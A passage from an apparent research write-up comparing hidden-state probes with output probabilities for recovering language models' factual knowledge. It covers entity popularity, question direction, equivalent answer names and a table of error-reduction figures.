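Popularity also affects some models' output more than others'. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped 600 entities by their number of Wikidata statements and measured the precision and recall of the facts models stated about them. Recall for DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0.354 for the least popular group to 0.472 for the most popular. For Llama 4 Scout, it was about 0.09 in every group. If popularity hardly changes what a model writes, a gap that varied with popularity would have to come from differences in probe accuracy on the model's hidden states.

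A subject's popularity is also only a rough guide to how often a particular fact about it appears in the training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that models gave the names of obscure organisations and other entities slightly more reliably than their founding years (29.9% versus 25.9%), and that the difference was larger for more prominent ones. The paper suggests that each fact needs enough mentions of its own, however famous its subject is.

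### The direction of the question

Models often answer a question better when it asks for a fact in the same direction as the training text stated it, at least when they have to produce the answer themselves. But Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between natural wording and wording close to the source text in 104 statistical tests, so the ranking experiment's use of only one wording per question is less of a concern.

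The ranking experiment didn't vary direction, but its spouse questions could be used to test whether direction matters. Marriage is symmetric, so "Who is X married to?" has the same form whether X is the famous partner or the obscure one. Texts about the obscure partner often mention the famous one, but texts about the famous partner may rarely mention the obscure one. If hidden knowledge comes partly from the direction of the training text, the probe's lead should be larger when the question names the famous partner.

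### Names with several forms

A correct answer can also rank below a wrong one because the model divides its probability among several names for it. Suppose a model gives the right manufacturer a total probability of 0.4, split equally among four forms of its name, and gives a wrong manufacturer 0.2 under a single name. The model is twice as likely to write the right company, but P(a|q) ranks the wrong one above all four forms, so K is 0. A probe scores each form on its own and doesn't have this problem.

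Such splitting is more likely for some relations than for others. For every correct answer identical to the gold answer, the samples contained about 4.4 correct answers in another form for manufacturers, 4.1 for spouses, 1.9 for authors and 1.5 for record labels, as calculated from the recall of exact string matching. The probe's lead over P(a|q) may therefore be inflated most for manufacturers and spouses.

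Splitting probability among equivalent names can't explain the 40% average gap that Gekhman and colleagues report, because that figure compares the probe with P(True), which also judges each form separately. Nor does it explain the Volvo B58 question, where all the correct forms together had a probability of only about 0.012. It could affect the gains from choosing a final answer if majority vote counts each form as a separate candidate. Grouping equivalent names before the vote would remove the effect without access to hidden states.

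### Large gaps and low starting points

Where a model is right 95% of the time, no method can gain more than 5 points. Comparing gains in points therefore favours difficult questions. One correction is to ask what share of the errors a method removes:

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{\text{new accuracy} - \text{old accuracy}}{1 - \text{old accuracy}}$$

The first four rows of this table show Calderon and colleagues' results on the effect of reasoning on encoded facts. The other rows show the effect of a probe, using results from Park and colleagues' multiple-choice tests and from the error types above.

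| Questions | Starting accuracy | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 11.3 | 73% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 20.1 | 55% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | 12 | 70% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74.0% | 19 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU Humanities | 59.9% | 2.6 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 21.3 | 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, mostly correct | 88% | 1 | 8% |
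| Mistral-7B-Instruct, two competing answers | 32% | 46 | 68% |

Calderon and colleagues write that reasoning helps most where recall is weakest. This is true in percentage points, but one would expect larger gains where accuracy starts lower. Reasoning removes a smaller share of the errors on rare facts than on popular ones, and about the same share on direct and reversed questions.

Low starting accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. The probe removes 6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on MMLU Humanities and 52% on TruthfulQA, although the model starts at almost the same accuracy on both. In the ranking experiment, the models never wrote a correct answer to 56% of the questions, and the probe ranked the gold answer first on at most about one in six of these.

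The breakdowns agree most closely that gaps are large on questions where the model favours one particular wrong answer. TruthfulQA consists of such questions, as does the consistently wrong type in TriviaQA, by definition. But the odd-one-out trick may account for part of the TruthfulQA gain, and the definition of the consistently wrong type guarantees that the probe can't do worse than majority vote. Liu and colleagues also found few cases on BoolQ and SciQ in which the output was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, so such questions may show the largest gaps but contribute little to a dataset's average.
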